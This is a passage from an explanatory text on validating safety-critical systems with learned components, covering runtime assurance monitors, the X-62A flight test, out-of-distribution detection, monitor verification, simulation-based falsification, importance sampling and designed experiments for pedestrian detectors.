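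If the sensors first detect the obstacle at 40 metres, the delay uses up 10 metres and leaves 30 for braking. The square of the speed at the obstacle is 20² − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100, so the car hits it at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. The monitor reacted at once and the brakes worked as specified, but the car was going too fast for the range of its sensors. With a range of 40 metres, the car can safely drive at no more than about 17.6 m/s. The monitor therefore has to limit the car's speed before any obstacle appears. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) makes the same point about spacecraft approaching each other, where the supervisor must slow the approach or obtain another observation while recovery is still possible.

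The 50-metre distance also depends on the assumptions. If the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel another 2 metres before the switch. If a wet road cuts the deceleration to 3 m/s², the distance rises to 77 metres. Such a guarantee requires a correct model of the vehicle, a limit on disturbances such as wind, and a verified set of states in which the fallback works. An estimator's reported typical error cannot serve as such a limit because the actual error can be larger.

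*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) turns the switching condition into a number that a computer can recalculate throughout a flight. The computer predicts how close the aircraft would come to any limit if the fallback took over now, and whether it would end in a state where the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely. The worse of these two results is the safety margin, which works like a barrier certificate with the sign reversed. For a car at distance d and speed v, the margin is d − 0.5v − v²/10, which is 10 metres at a distance of 60 metres and a speed of 20 m/s. The fallback must have full control by the time the margin reaches zero.

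The system blends the two controllers instead of switching suddenly between them. The fallback's share of the command is e^(−β × margin), where β sets how early the fallback intervenes. If β were 0.2 per metre, the fallback would contribute about 14 percent of the command at a margin of 10 metres and all of it at zero.

### A flight test

Singletary and colleagues tested this system in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. They completed 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot took the place of the unverified controller and tried to break the limits. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system kept the aircraft between them. In another, the pilot pulled up much harder than the 4 g limit allowed, and the measured load exceeded the limit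 by a fraction of a g.

The team reports success on all 14 test points. However, the load on the real aircraft overshot its limit by a fraction of a g, which the equations behind the system imply cannot happen. The overshoot probably did no harm, and engineers could allow for it by setting the limit lower, but it shows that the guarantee applies only to the model. The model also ignores wind and treats the aircraft as a single point. Fourteen successes alone would support only the claim that the failure probability is below about 19 percent, so most of the confidence must come from the proof. The tests also didn't include a learned controller, which might issue commands that no pilot would.

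### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

The aircraft's monitor uses physical quantities that ordinary instruments measure, such as altitude and load. The pedestrian brake is harder to monitor because its radar can measure the distance to an object but cannot reliably distinguish a person from other objects. A fallback that braked for every radar echo would also brake for road signs and drain covers, which is the ghost braking that the SMIRK team wanted to prevent. If engineers had a verified monitor that could recognise pedestrians, they wouldn't need the network.

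A monitor can check whether the camera image resembles the training data, as SMIRK's does. Such an out-of-distribution monitor does not measure danger, because the network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly or miss a pedestrian in a familiar one.

A network's own confidence is an unreliable monitor, because the network can be confidently wrong in new conditions. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *GURU*, writing that a model's confidence "shares every blind spot of the model it is judging". They work for a company that is promoting an alternative design, but the objection is sound. Conformal prediction doesn't remove the problem, because its guarantee can fail when conditions change.

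An out-of-distribution monitor usually gives each image a score and raises an alarm above some threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer unfamiliar scenes but raises more false alarms. Suppose a car makes 100,000 approaches to pedestrians, 100 of which involve something unfamiliar. The results at three thresholds might be:

| Threshold | Unfamiliar scenes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 9,990 |
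| Medium | 5 | 1,998 |
| High | 30 | 100 |

At the medium threshold, the monitor wrongly flags only 2 percent of familiar scenes, yet 95 percent of its alarms are false because unfamiliar scenes are rare. If every alarm made the car brake hard, the monitor could well cause more harm than it prevented. Slowing down gently would make false alarms less harmful. The monitor could also wait for five more images before raising an alarm, but at ten images a second this takes half a second, and a car travelling at 20 m/s would need 60 metres to stop instead of 50.

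The missed-alarm rate is harder to estimate than the false-alarm rate because ordinary driving provides plenty of familiar scenes but few unfamiliar ones. By the 3/n rule, showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of unfamiliar scenes requires testing it on 300 independent unfamiliar scenes without a miss. Those scenes must also be representative of the ones the car will meet later.

The National Academies committee suggests training the detector on increasing numbers of known novelties, testing it each time on others left out of training, and extrapolating the trend in its performance. This estimate also requires the known novelties to be representative. The committee thinks detection of departures from the operational design domain is easier to evaluate, particularly if independent teams specify and collect the test data.

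### A watchdog in orbit

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette et al., 2026) reports a test of a learned monitor on flight data from a small satellite. A neural network set the direction in which the satellite should point, and had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The monitor, BetterNet, is a statistical model fitted to simulated runs. It uses the activity of the network's internal neurons to predict whether the satellite will meet both requirements, and also gives an outlier score for unfamiliar situations.

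BetterNet's predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That would be nearly six minutes of warning. The outlier score stayed low, meaning the flight resembled the simulations.

This is encouraging, but a single example doesn't give a rate of missed or false alarms. Since the situation was familiar, it also doesn't show whether the outlier score would rise in an unfamiliar one. The network turned the sensor away from the target to avoid the Sun, which was not a malfunction. No direction can meet both requirements when the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target, and engineers can calculate long in advance when that will happen, without a learned monitor. Hobbs and colleagues give no results for the part of the system that intervenes, leaving those to future work.

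### Verifying the monitor

Runtime assurance makes the monitor critical, so its code needs checking too. NASA engineers write some of their monitors in Copilot, a language for describing what to compute from streams of measurements. A compiler translates the description into C, and a mistake in the translation could disable an alarm. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks the translation of each monitor separately. It works this way because proving that a compiler is correct for every program can take a team years.

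Their example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on if the average is below 18 degrees and turns it off above 21. The C code keeps the five temperatures in an array and overwrites the oldest one at each step. CopilotVerifier proves three things:

1. The description and the C code start with the same five temperatures.
2. If their temperatures match before a step, they match after it, whatever the new measurement is.
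3. At every step, both send the same signals with the same values.

It follows by induction that the two always behave alike. Computer scientists call this step-by-step correspondence a bisimulation. For the thermostat, the tool splits the proof for a single step into 44 small logical statements, including checks that the code never reads outside its array. An automatic solver then proves each statement.

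CopilotVerifier found bugs in the Copilot compiler, including unsafe memory use and a sign function that returned 1 instead of 0 for zero. Scott and colleagues used it on a monitor that checks whether a drone is too close to another aircraft, and the solver proved the main statement in less than a second. A team at NASA's Langley Research Center used the tool to verify monitors that flew on drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team added randomised tests to check that the monitors didn't crash or use too much time and memory.

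The proof still relies on the C compiler Clang and on the tool's own models of the two languages. By default, CopilotVerifier checks that both versions apply the same floating-point operations in the same order, but not what those operations compute. The proof also does not show that the description was right. If the description assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² and the road is icy, the verified monitor will follow the description but calculate a switching distance that is too short.

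### Whether the network still needs verifying

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that a learned component may behave unexpectedly, but that the architecture prevents this from affecting safety. This is plausible if a safe fallback exists and the monitor can measure the danger without learned perception.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration that comes close to meeting both conditions. A neural network and a conventional backup each plan a route around another aircraft, and a separate program, the monitor, predicts where each plan leads and selects one. The monitor needs no camera because the other aircraft broadcasts its position by radio. An aircraft that did not broadcast would need some other form of detection, perhaps a learned one. The team also tried the system with a deliberately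 defective network, but the slides give no figures for how often the system worked.

Finding a safe fallback can be just as much of an obstacle. A pump that delivers painkillers can usually stop without endangering the patient, but a ventilator can't. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. For the pedestrian brake, doing nothing risks hitting a person and braking without good reason risks a crash, so neither is always a safe fallback. The radar can't show which is right, so the network still needs verifying.

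Even where both conditions hold, the system's failure rate depends on how often the monitor and fallback are needed. Suppose that together they fail one in every 10,000 times they are needed, perhaps because of a faulty sensor or worn brakes. If they are needed once an hour, the system fails about once every 10,000 hours. To reach one failure per billion hours, they must be needed no more than once in 100,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that rate would take 300,000 hours of driving without a takeover, and separately supporting the one-in-10,000 failure rate would take 30,000 staged takeovers without a failure.

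That is far less than the 3 billion hours needed to test the whole system directly, and a fleet of 1,000 cars could drive 300,000 hours in a few months. But the two rates can be multiplied only if the fallback is no more likely to fail in situations where the network fails than in others. Heavy rain could make both failures more likely by obscuring the camera's view and lengthening the braking distance.

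## Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers can vary the weather, traffic and pedestrians in a simulator to find failures without putting anyone at risk. For example, they might discover that heavy rain disables both a car's camera and its fallback. They usually treat the car's software as a black box, choosing the conditions, running the simulation and observing the outcome without analysing the network inside. This works for networks of any size, but it can't prove that no failure exists.

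Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks:

- Falsification looks for any failure at all.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure that is most probable in real use.
- Failure probability estimation measures how often the system fails.

Disturbances are the conditions that the simulator varies. For the pedestrian brake, these might be the moment the person steps out, their walking speed and the colour of their coat. Falsification requires only a list of possible disturbances, while the other two tasks also require the probability of each one.

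### Turning a requirement into a score

If a simulator reports only whether each run failed, a search has no guidance until it finds a failure. Falsification tools therefore score how close each run came to violating the specification.

Engineers often write the specification in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how measured quantities change over time, such as "the car always stays more than 1 metre from the pedestrian". The margin at each moment is the distance in metres minus 1. Because the requirement has to hold throughout the run, the run's robustness is its smallest margin. If the car gets no closer than 4 metres, the robustness is 3. If it gets as close as 0.4 metres, the robustness is −0.6, and a negative value means the run violated the requirement.

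In longer formulas, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "eventually" takes the largest margin over time. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Either separation is enough to keep them safe, so the margin is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. At 450 feet horizontally and 150 feet vertically, the margin is 50.

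An optimiser then changes the disturbances to lower the score. Suppose the car stops 5 metres from the pedestrian when the pedestrian steps out after 2 seconds, but only 2 metres away when the delay is 2.5 seconds. The optimiser tries longer delays until the car hits the pedestrian. The simulator already stores the pedestrian's position, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

The score can also fail to guide the search towards a failure. If the two aircraft are 5,000 feet apart horizontally, the margin is 4,500 whether their vertical separation is 2,000 feet or 200. Bringing their altitudes together therefore doesn't improve the score, although a near collision requires it. Engineers can rescale each quantity by its range, but Corso and colleagues note that the range may not be known in advance. The problem can also arise with a learned detector. If it misses people only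 when they wear one narrow shade of coat, runs with slightly different shades may all score as safe, so the scores don't guide the optimiser to the dangerous shade.

Falsification also tends to converge on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, report that searches using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which choices earn the most reward) likewise keep returning to failures they have already found. Their remedy combines simulators of different accuracy and tracks how well the search has explored each part of the problem. They demonstrated it only in a simple grid world.

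### Controllers without explicit limits

A search needs a requirement to test, and some of a traditional controller's requirements are visible in its design. For example, a "saturation" block may cap the current sent to a motor. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) examined whether such blocks are still present when the controller uses AI. They classified the controller blocks in 62 existing models from ten application areas, half traditional and half AI-enabled, all built in Simulink, a widely used program for designing controllers from connected blocks. They did not replace one kind of controller with the other or test either against requirements, so the study does not show which kind fails more often.

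The category that includes saturation blocks appears in 10 of the 31 traditional controllers and 4 of the 31 AI-enabled ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that explicit limits largely disappear from AI-enabled models because developers handle them during training, for instance by penalising violations. Yet the 13 practitioners they surveyed rated these blocks as more essential in AI-enabled controllers (3.1 out of 5) than in traditional ones (2.5).

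Their figures support a narrower conclusion. None of the 23 controllers trained by reinforcement learning has such a block, but all 23 use the same standard Simulink structure, so they are closer to one example than to 23. Of the other eight AI-enabled controllers, four have such a block, a higher share than among the traditional ones. Still, a training penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, so where a limit exists only as a penalty, a tester has to restate it as a specification and search for violations.

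### The likeliest failures

A search with enough freedom can nearly always cause a crash. For example, it can make an oncoming car swerve into the wrong lane too late for any automated car to avoid it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore look for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

The method uses reinforcement learning. At each step of the simulation, the program chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward. At the end, it receives a fixed bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it did not. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so among all the failures, the most probable sequence has the highest total reward.

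Suppose two ten-step sequences both end with the car hitting the pedestrian. In one, each of the person's movements has a probability of 0.3, for a total of −12.0 before the bonus. In the other, nine movements have a probability of 0.5, but the last is a leap with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the total is −15.4. The sequence without the leap scores higher because it is about 30 times as probable. The bonus has to be large enough that an improbable failure still scores higher than a probable near miss.

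Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners from the same family as ACAS Xu. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software as a compiled program whose internal state could not be observed. The search therefore controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same flight, so the search could replay a flight up to any moment and then continue it differently.

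A search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft found near mid-air collisions in 18. Random simulation found none in the computing times compared. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds it took a pilot to respond to the first advisory, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 near mid-air collisions. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and then the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

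The search chose disturbances to cause failures, so 18 percent and 25 percent are not failure rates. The ranking by likelihood depends on the model of pilot behaviour. Lee and colleagues think that some of the sudden manoeuvres they found are even rarer than their model predicts, since real pilots get an earlier traffic alert that the simulator leaves out. When a search finds nothing, engineers can't tell whether no failure was possible or the search missed one.

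The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was designed to replace, and rewarded the search when only one of them failed. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 near collisions under ACAS X, from 10 encounters. With the roles reversed, they found 39 under TCAS, from 22 encounters. After retraining a detector, a car maker could use the same technique to look for pedestrians that the old version detects and the new one misses.

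### Estimating a rare failure rate

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run random simulations and count the failures. If the failure probability is p, n runs produce about np failures, and chance typically changes that count by about √(np). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(np). An error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, or about 100 million runs if the system fails once in a million runs. Only 3 million runs without a failure would bring the 3/n bound down to one in a million, but that bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate.

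Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous scenarios more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the brake fails in that scenario and 0 if it does not. Engineers choose another distribution, the proposal q(x), and multiply and divide by it:

p = Σ I(x) P(x) = Σ I(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

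The last expression is the average of I(x) P(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from the proposal q. Engineers can therefore draw scenarios from q and count each failure as P(x)/q(x) failures instead of one.

For example, suppose a person in a dark coat steps out from behind a van in 1 of every 10,000 approaches, and the brake fails in 1 percent of these cases and never otherwise. The probability of failure is then one in a million per approach. If engineers put this scene in half of their simulations, the brake fails in 0.5 percent of runs. They weight each failure by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and multiplying 0.5 percent by 0.0002 gives the same probability of one in a million. But to see 100 failures, they need about 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

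A poor proposal can miss failures. Suppose the brake also fails half the time when a child runs out from behind a hedge, which happens in 1 of every 100,000 approaches. The true failure probability is then six in a million. If the proposal never includes the child, the estimate stays near one in a million however many simulations the engineers run, even as its calculated margin of error shrinks.

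In theory, the proposal only needs to give some probability to every scenario that could cause a failure, but in practice that probability can be too small. If the child appears once in 10 million runs, a test of 20,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. If such a failure did occur, its weight of 100 would raise the estimate to about 5 in 1,000, more than 800 times too high. The estimates would be correct on average over many such tests, but nearly every one would be far too low.

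Engineers can avoid such large weights by drawing some runs from ordinary traffic. If a tenth of the runs come from there, no weight can exceed 10. But the child would still appear in only about one run in a million, so someone has to find that scene first. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability can also accomplish the other two tasks, finding individual failures and identifying the most likely one, because it involves mapping where failures lie. This saves effort, but a region that the method never samples is missing from all three answers.

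### Training traffic to test a car

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to provide the proposal distribution. In their simulator, other vehicles usually drive as they do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network raises the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the automated car. The weight of each crash is the product, over all time steps, of the ordinary probability of the other vehicles' manoeuvres divided by their altered probability.

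Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing dangerous happens in most of the data. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments with no immediate risk of a crash and joined up the rest, a method they call dense learning. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a network only to cause crashes. Dense learning discarded 99.3 percent of the time steps, and the network learned to raise the crash rate. A network trained on all the data with ordinary reinforcement learning did not.

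For the actual tests, the reward penalised crashes that had large weights, because large weights make the estimate unreliable. When the network learned from traffic it was controlling, the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate, a real case of a proposal hiding failures. Collecting the training data with a fixed policy corrected this.

The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent.

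| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track (Mcity) | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

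On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100. The reduction was smaller because the crashes had unequal weights, and a few large weights can dominate the estimate. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to train the network.

The evidence for the two-lane highway is strong because Feng and colleagues also ran about 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The weighted crash rates from the trained traffic agreed with these results within the precision of the estimates, both overall and for each type of crash.

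The track tests lack such a check. A real Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on an empty track while a simulator added virtual vehicles around it. Nobody could drive 25 million track tests, so that figure must come from a calculation, probably based on the crash rate the team had just estimated. If so, a trained environment that missed some kinds of crash would make the estimated crash rate too low and the reduction in tests look even greater.

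The track comparison is also between numbers of tests, not between the crash rates of the real car and a simulated copy, so it can't show how well a simulation predicts what the car will do. The tests used the real car's steering, brakes and computer, but its sensors never had to detect a real vehicle nearby.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to create adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned methods can expose failures. The citation is a sign of influence, but it doesn't independently replicate the speed-up.

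### Whether the simulator is right

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates match, on average, the results from ordinary simulated traffic. The estimates can still be wrong for real roads if the simulated traffic differs from real traffic. The simulated drivers choose among 33 actions every tenth of a second, complete every lane change in one second, and base their decisions only on current positions and speeds. Real drivers, by contrast, may overtake less carefully after ten minutes behind a slow lorry. The tests also do not vary the weather.

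Sensors are another source of error. Lee and colleagues gave the aircraft noiseless sensors. A search in a simulator with noiseless sensors can find bad decisions, but it can't find perception failures, such as a camera missing a pedestrian because of low sun. To check simulated images, engineers could recreate real scenes in the simulator and compare the detector's errors on the real and simulated images. Similar errors would be better evidence that the simulated images are suitable for testing than their looking realistic to a person.

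Some failures exist only in the simulator. Lee and colleagues found a near collision in which the aircraft started out heading away from each other while turning towards each other, and it is unclear how they could have got into those positions. An optimiser makes this problem worse because it looks for low scores regardless of their cause. If the simulated road is too slippery at one speed, random runs may seldom be affected, but a search could return that speed repeatedly.

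Hardware tests can also reveal problems that simulation missed. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris, with 20 written requirements that its developers checked in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation conflicted with the hardware's limitations.

Engineers could measure both kinds of error by repeating simulated runs on a track with a dummy pedestrian. Suppose they repeat 40 simulated failures and 25 recur. The other 15 may be simulator errors that waste the engineers' time. Suppose they also repeat 100 runs in which the simulated car stopped safely, and the real car hits the dummy in two. This is much worse because, if the sample is representative, the real brake fails in about 2 percent of the runs that the simulator counts as safe, and a simulated failure rate of one in a million would greatly understate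 the real rate.

Engineers could also reuse Peper and colleagues' model check by building the error model from simulated images and comparing it with the detector's errors on the road. They would need to measure the true positions there.

### Learned simulators

Some developers now use neural networks, often called world models, as simulators. A world model learns from recorded drives to predict the next camera image, given the recent images and the car's steering and braking. Its images can look more realistic than conventional computer graphics, and nobody has to build each street by hand. The generator that replaced the camera in the taxiing proof is a similar but smaller network, though it produces single images from a known position.

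A run is harder to score when the world model produces only images. A conventional simulator stores the distance to the pedestrian, but with such a world model, another network may have to estimate that distance from the generated images, and its estimate can be wrong. If this network and the system under test both fail to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat, the run will count as safe.

Recorded drives also contain few crashes, so a world model trained on them has the least data about the situations that a falsification search looks for. The search may find a sequence in which a pedestrian disappears between two images and reappears in front of the car. The simulated car would then hit the pedestrian because of an error in the world model, not in the driving system.

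*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* reports that driving methods based on world models show promising performance on highways. This is weak evidence that a world model is suitable for testing, because a controller can drive well even if the model it learned from misrepresents rare events. Stronger evidence would come from real drives that the developers kept out of training. They could start the world model from the first few seconds of each drive, let the car's software drive from there, and check whether the software brakes as late and fails to detect pedestrians as often as it does on the road. Few of these drives would include collisions, so the developers would still need staged tests on a track to check how the model simulates them.

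## Designed experiments and trials

Suppose a million images recorded on the road show that a pedestrian detector misses more people at dusk than at noon. The cause may be the dim light, or it may be the dark coats that many people wear when they walk home at dusk in winter. A million more images from the same streets would contain the same mixture of lighting and clothing. In a designed experiment, engineers choose the conditions, so they can separate the two effects by showing the detector dark coats at noon and light coats at dusk as often as the usual combinations.

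A factor is a condition that the experimenters vary, and its levels are its possible values. Coat colour could be a factor with the levels dark and light. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other, for instance if a dark coat causes misses only at dusk.

On a test track, engineers should run the trials in random order. If they did all the dark-coat runs in the afternoon, when dust had settled on the lens, they might blame the coat for misses that the dust caused. They can't switch between noon and dusk from one run to the next, so they have to repeat the test on several days and treat each evening, not each run, as one observation of dusk. Repeating runs (replication) shows how much the results vary when conditions stay the same. Ten images from one approach don't count as ten repetitions, because their errors are correlated.

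Engineers also need to choose their hypothesis before the test. If they divide a test set into 40 subgroups and test each at the 5 percent level, they should expect about two false findings when the detector works equally well in all of them. A surprising result in one subgroup is a good reason to run another experiment, but it is weak evidence by itself.

SMIRK's simulator runs had some of this structure. Every human figure went through the same scenarios, so differences in speed or distance can't explain a difference between figures. But if the detector did worse on the boy, the cause could be his height or his absence from the training data. Training a second network with the boy included and one of the adults left out would help separate the two explanations.

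### The detector alone and the car in use

These examples concern the detector, but safety on the road depends on the whole car. The National Academies committee distinguishes learner-centric evaluation, which tests the model alone, from application-centric evaluation, which tests the complete system in its real surroundings. An experiment on the whole car would add factors such as worn brakes, a heavy load and the driver's reaction to a false alarm, and it would record collisions or stopping distances instead of the number of images the detector gets wrong.

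The committee also distinguishes three qualities:

- Reliability is good performance under controlled and expected conditions, such as SMIRK's clear daylight.
- Robustness is continued good performance when conditions differ somewhat from the expected ones, as in a light haze.
- Resilience is the ability to perform or recover when something unexpected happens, such as mud covering the lens.

Small changes to the machine can affect its performance as much as changes in the weather. In one of the committee's examples, a robot's success rate at grasping objects dropped drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed.

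According to the committee, machine-learning researchers had mostly measured the reliability of models as of the end of 2024. They had begun to study robustness but had largely neglected resilience, and application-centric methods barely existed. Tests of resilience have the same problem as tests of novelty detectors, because a planned disturbance is no longer unexpected. One solution is for a separate team to choose the disturbances and keep them secret from the developers until the day of the test.

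### Covering every pair of conditions

Suppose the engineers identify ten factors, including light, weather, and the pedestrian's coat and speed, and give each one four levels. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute per simulated run, trying them all would take about two years.

A covering array is a much shorter list of runs that contains every pair of levels at least once. With just three two-level factors, four runs are enough:

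1. Noon, light coat, clear air
2. Noon, dark coat, fog
3. Dusk, light coat, fog
4. Dusk, dark coat, clear air

Any two conditions from different factors occur together in at least one run on this list. But the list doesn't include a dark coat at dusk in fog, which may be the worst case. Covering every combination of three conditions would take all eight runs.

The ten four-level factors give 720 pairs of levels. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (2010) lists 24 runs as the smallest known size for covering them all, and 19 as the lowest that might be possible. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues found a 24-run array for twelve such factors by simulated annealing, a random search that gradually stops accepting changes for the worse. Engineers with ten factors can drop two columns from the array. The US standards institute NIST explains that the smallest possible size is generally unknown, except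 for pairs of two-level factors.

If the engineers instead picked 24 combinations at random, they would miss about 150 of the 720 pairs. They would need about 100 random combinations to reduce the expected number of missed pairs to one.

Covering larger combinations takes many more runs. The best arrays known in 2010 needed 112 runs to cover every combination of three levels, 508 for four and 11,197 for six. In the conventional software that researchers examined, testing all pairs would have revealed about 70 percent of the faults, testing all triples about 90 percent, and testing all combinations of six would have revealed every fault, which suggests that larger combinations need not be tested. These percentages may not apply to a neural network. A programmer's mistake often affects only a line of code that runs when two or three conditions coincide, whereas a network's miss can depend on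 small contributions from thousands of pixels.

A covering array also works best when a bad combination always causes a failure. In the 24-run array, many pairs occur only once. If the detector misses 30 percent of people in dark coats at dusk, a single run with that pair has a 70 percent chance of not showing the problem. Repeating the whole array ten times cuts that chance to about 3 percent but requires 240 runs.

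### Seven factors in eight runs

A fractional factorial design is usually better for estimating how much each factor matters. It tests a fraction of the possible combinations, chosen so that engineers can estimate every factor's effect from the same runs. The table shows a standard design for seven two-level factors, which have 128 possible combinations. The miss rates in the last column are invented.

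| Run | Dusk | Dark coat | Wet road | Fog | Child | Parked van | Running | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | 2% |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | 2% |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2% |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | 22% |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 2% |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | 2% |
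| 7 | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | 2% |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 22% |

The eight runs cover every combination of the first three factors. The engineers code yes as +1 and no as −1, then fill in the fog column by multiplying the entries for dusk and dark coat. They fill in the last three columns using other products. Each factor is then present in four runs and absent in four, and its estimated effect is the difference between the average results of the two groups.

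The miss rates in this example are invented, and fog has no effect on them. The detector misses 22 percent of people in dark coats at dusk and 2 percent of everyone else. But both runs with a dark coat at dusk also have fog, so the average miss rate is 12 percent in the foggy runs (1, 4, 5 and 8) and 2 percent in the others, and fog seems to add 10 percentage points. Dusk and dark coats also appear to add 10 points each. The eight results cannot show whether the third effect belongs to fog or to the interaction of dusk and dark coats, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

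The engineers can find out by running eight more tests with every yes and no reversed. In these, a dark coat at dusk always comes with clear air, so fog seems to reduce the miss rate by 10 points. Averaged over all 16 runs, the effect of fog is zero, while dusk and dark coats still add 10 points each. The interaction between dusk and dark coats is still aliased with the interaction between a wet road and running, and with the one between a child and a parked van. A small experiment that varies only the light and the coat would show which of these is real.

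These designs therefore suit different stages of testing. A covering array helps find combinations that fail outright, especially when there are many factors with several levels. A fractional factorial can then show which factors matter, if most interactions are small. When only two or three factors remain, engineers can test every combination. All three designs fix the runs before any results come in, unlike adaptive searches that steer a simulator towards failures.

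### How many approaches to test

Engineers can calculate the size of an experiment before they start. Suppose they want to detect a rise in the miss rate from 2 to 5 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false finding if there is no difference, and want an 80 percent chance of finding the rise if it is real. The usual approximation for the number of independent approaches at each level is

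n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. Here n is about 586. To detect a rise to only 3.5 percent, half as large, they would need about 1,860 at each level.

The design in the table uses 147 approaches in each of its eight conditions, or 1,176 in total, which gives 588 at each level of all seven factors. Changing one factor at a time would take 586 approaches for the baseline and 586 for each of the seven changes, or 4,688 in total. The reduction is useful only if the interactions between factors are small enough that the effects can still be interpreted.

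A sequential design lets engineers check the results during a trial and stop early. They have to plan these checks because each one adds another chance of a false finding. If there is no difference and they test at the 5 percent level at five equally spaced points, they have about a 14 percent chance of a false finding. Sequential designs use a stricter threshold at each check to keep the overall chance at 5 percent.

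### Tests for shortcuts

An experiment can also show whether the detector relies on the wrong evidence. In the zebra crossing case, engineers would take 1,000 images of people on crossings, digitally remove the stripes from a copy of each, and run the detector on both versions. The person, coat and light would be the same in each pair.

Suppose the system finds the person in both versions of 920 images, in neither version of 20, only with the stripes in 55, and only without them in 5. The 60 images where the two versions gave different results matter most. If the stripes made no difference, these images should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 55 to 5 would occur by chance less than once in a billion experiments.

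The editing itself could be the cause, though, because removing the stripes may leave a blurred patch beside the person's legs that confuses the detector. The engineers therefore need a control, such as images in which they edit an equally large patch of road without stripes.

The National Academies committee recommends tests of this kind, including some that randomly alter irrelevant inputs. It also wants engineers to be able to see which parts of an image led to an answer, though checking this is laborious. Its most ambitious goal is to guarantee that everything a component learns has a causal basis. Methods for this often require controlled interventions in the training data, which may be hard to arrange in safety-critical applications.

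Both kinds of test are limited by their reliance on human judgement. Someone has to suspect that the stripes matter before removing them, and an engineer looking at highlighted pixels has to recognise that they are the wrong ones.

### Test data from another team

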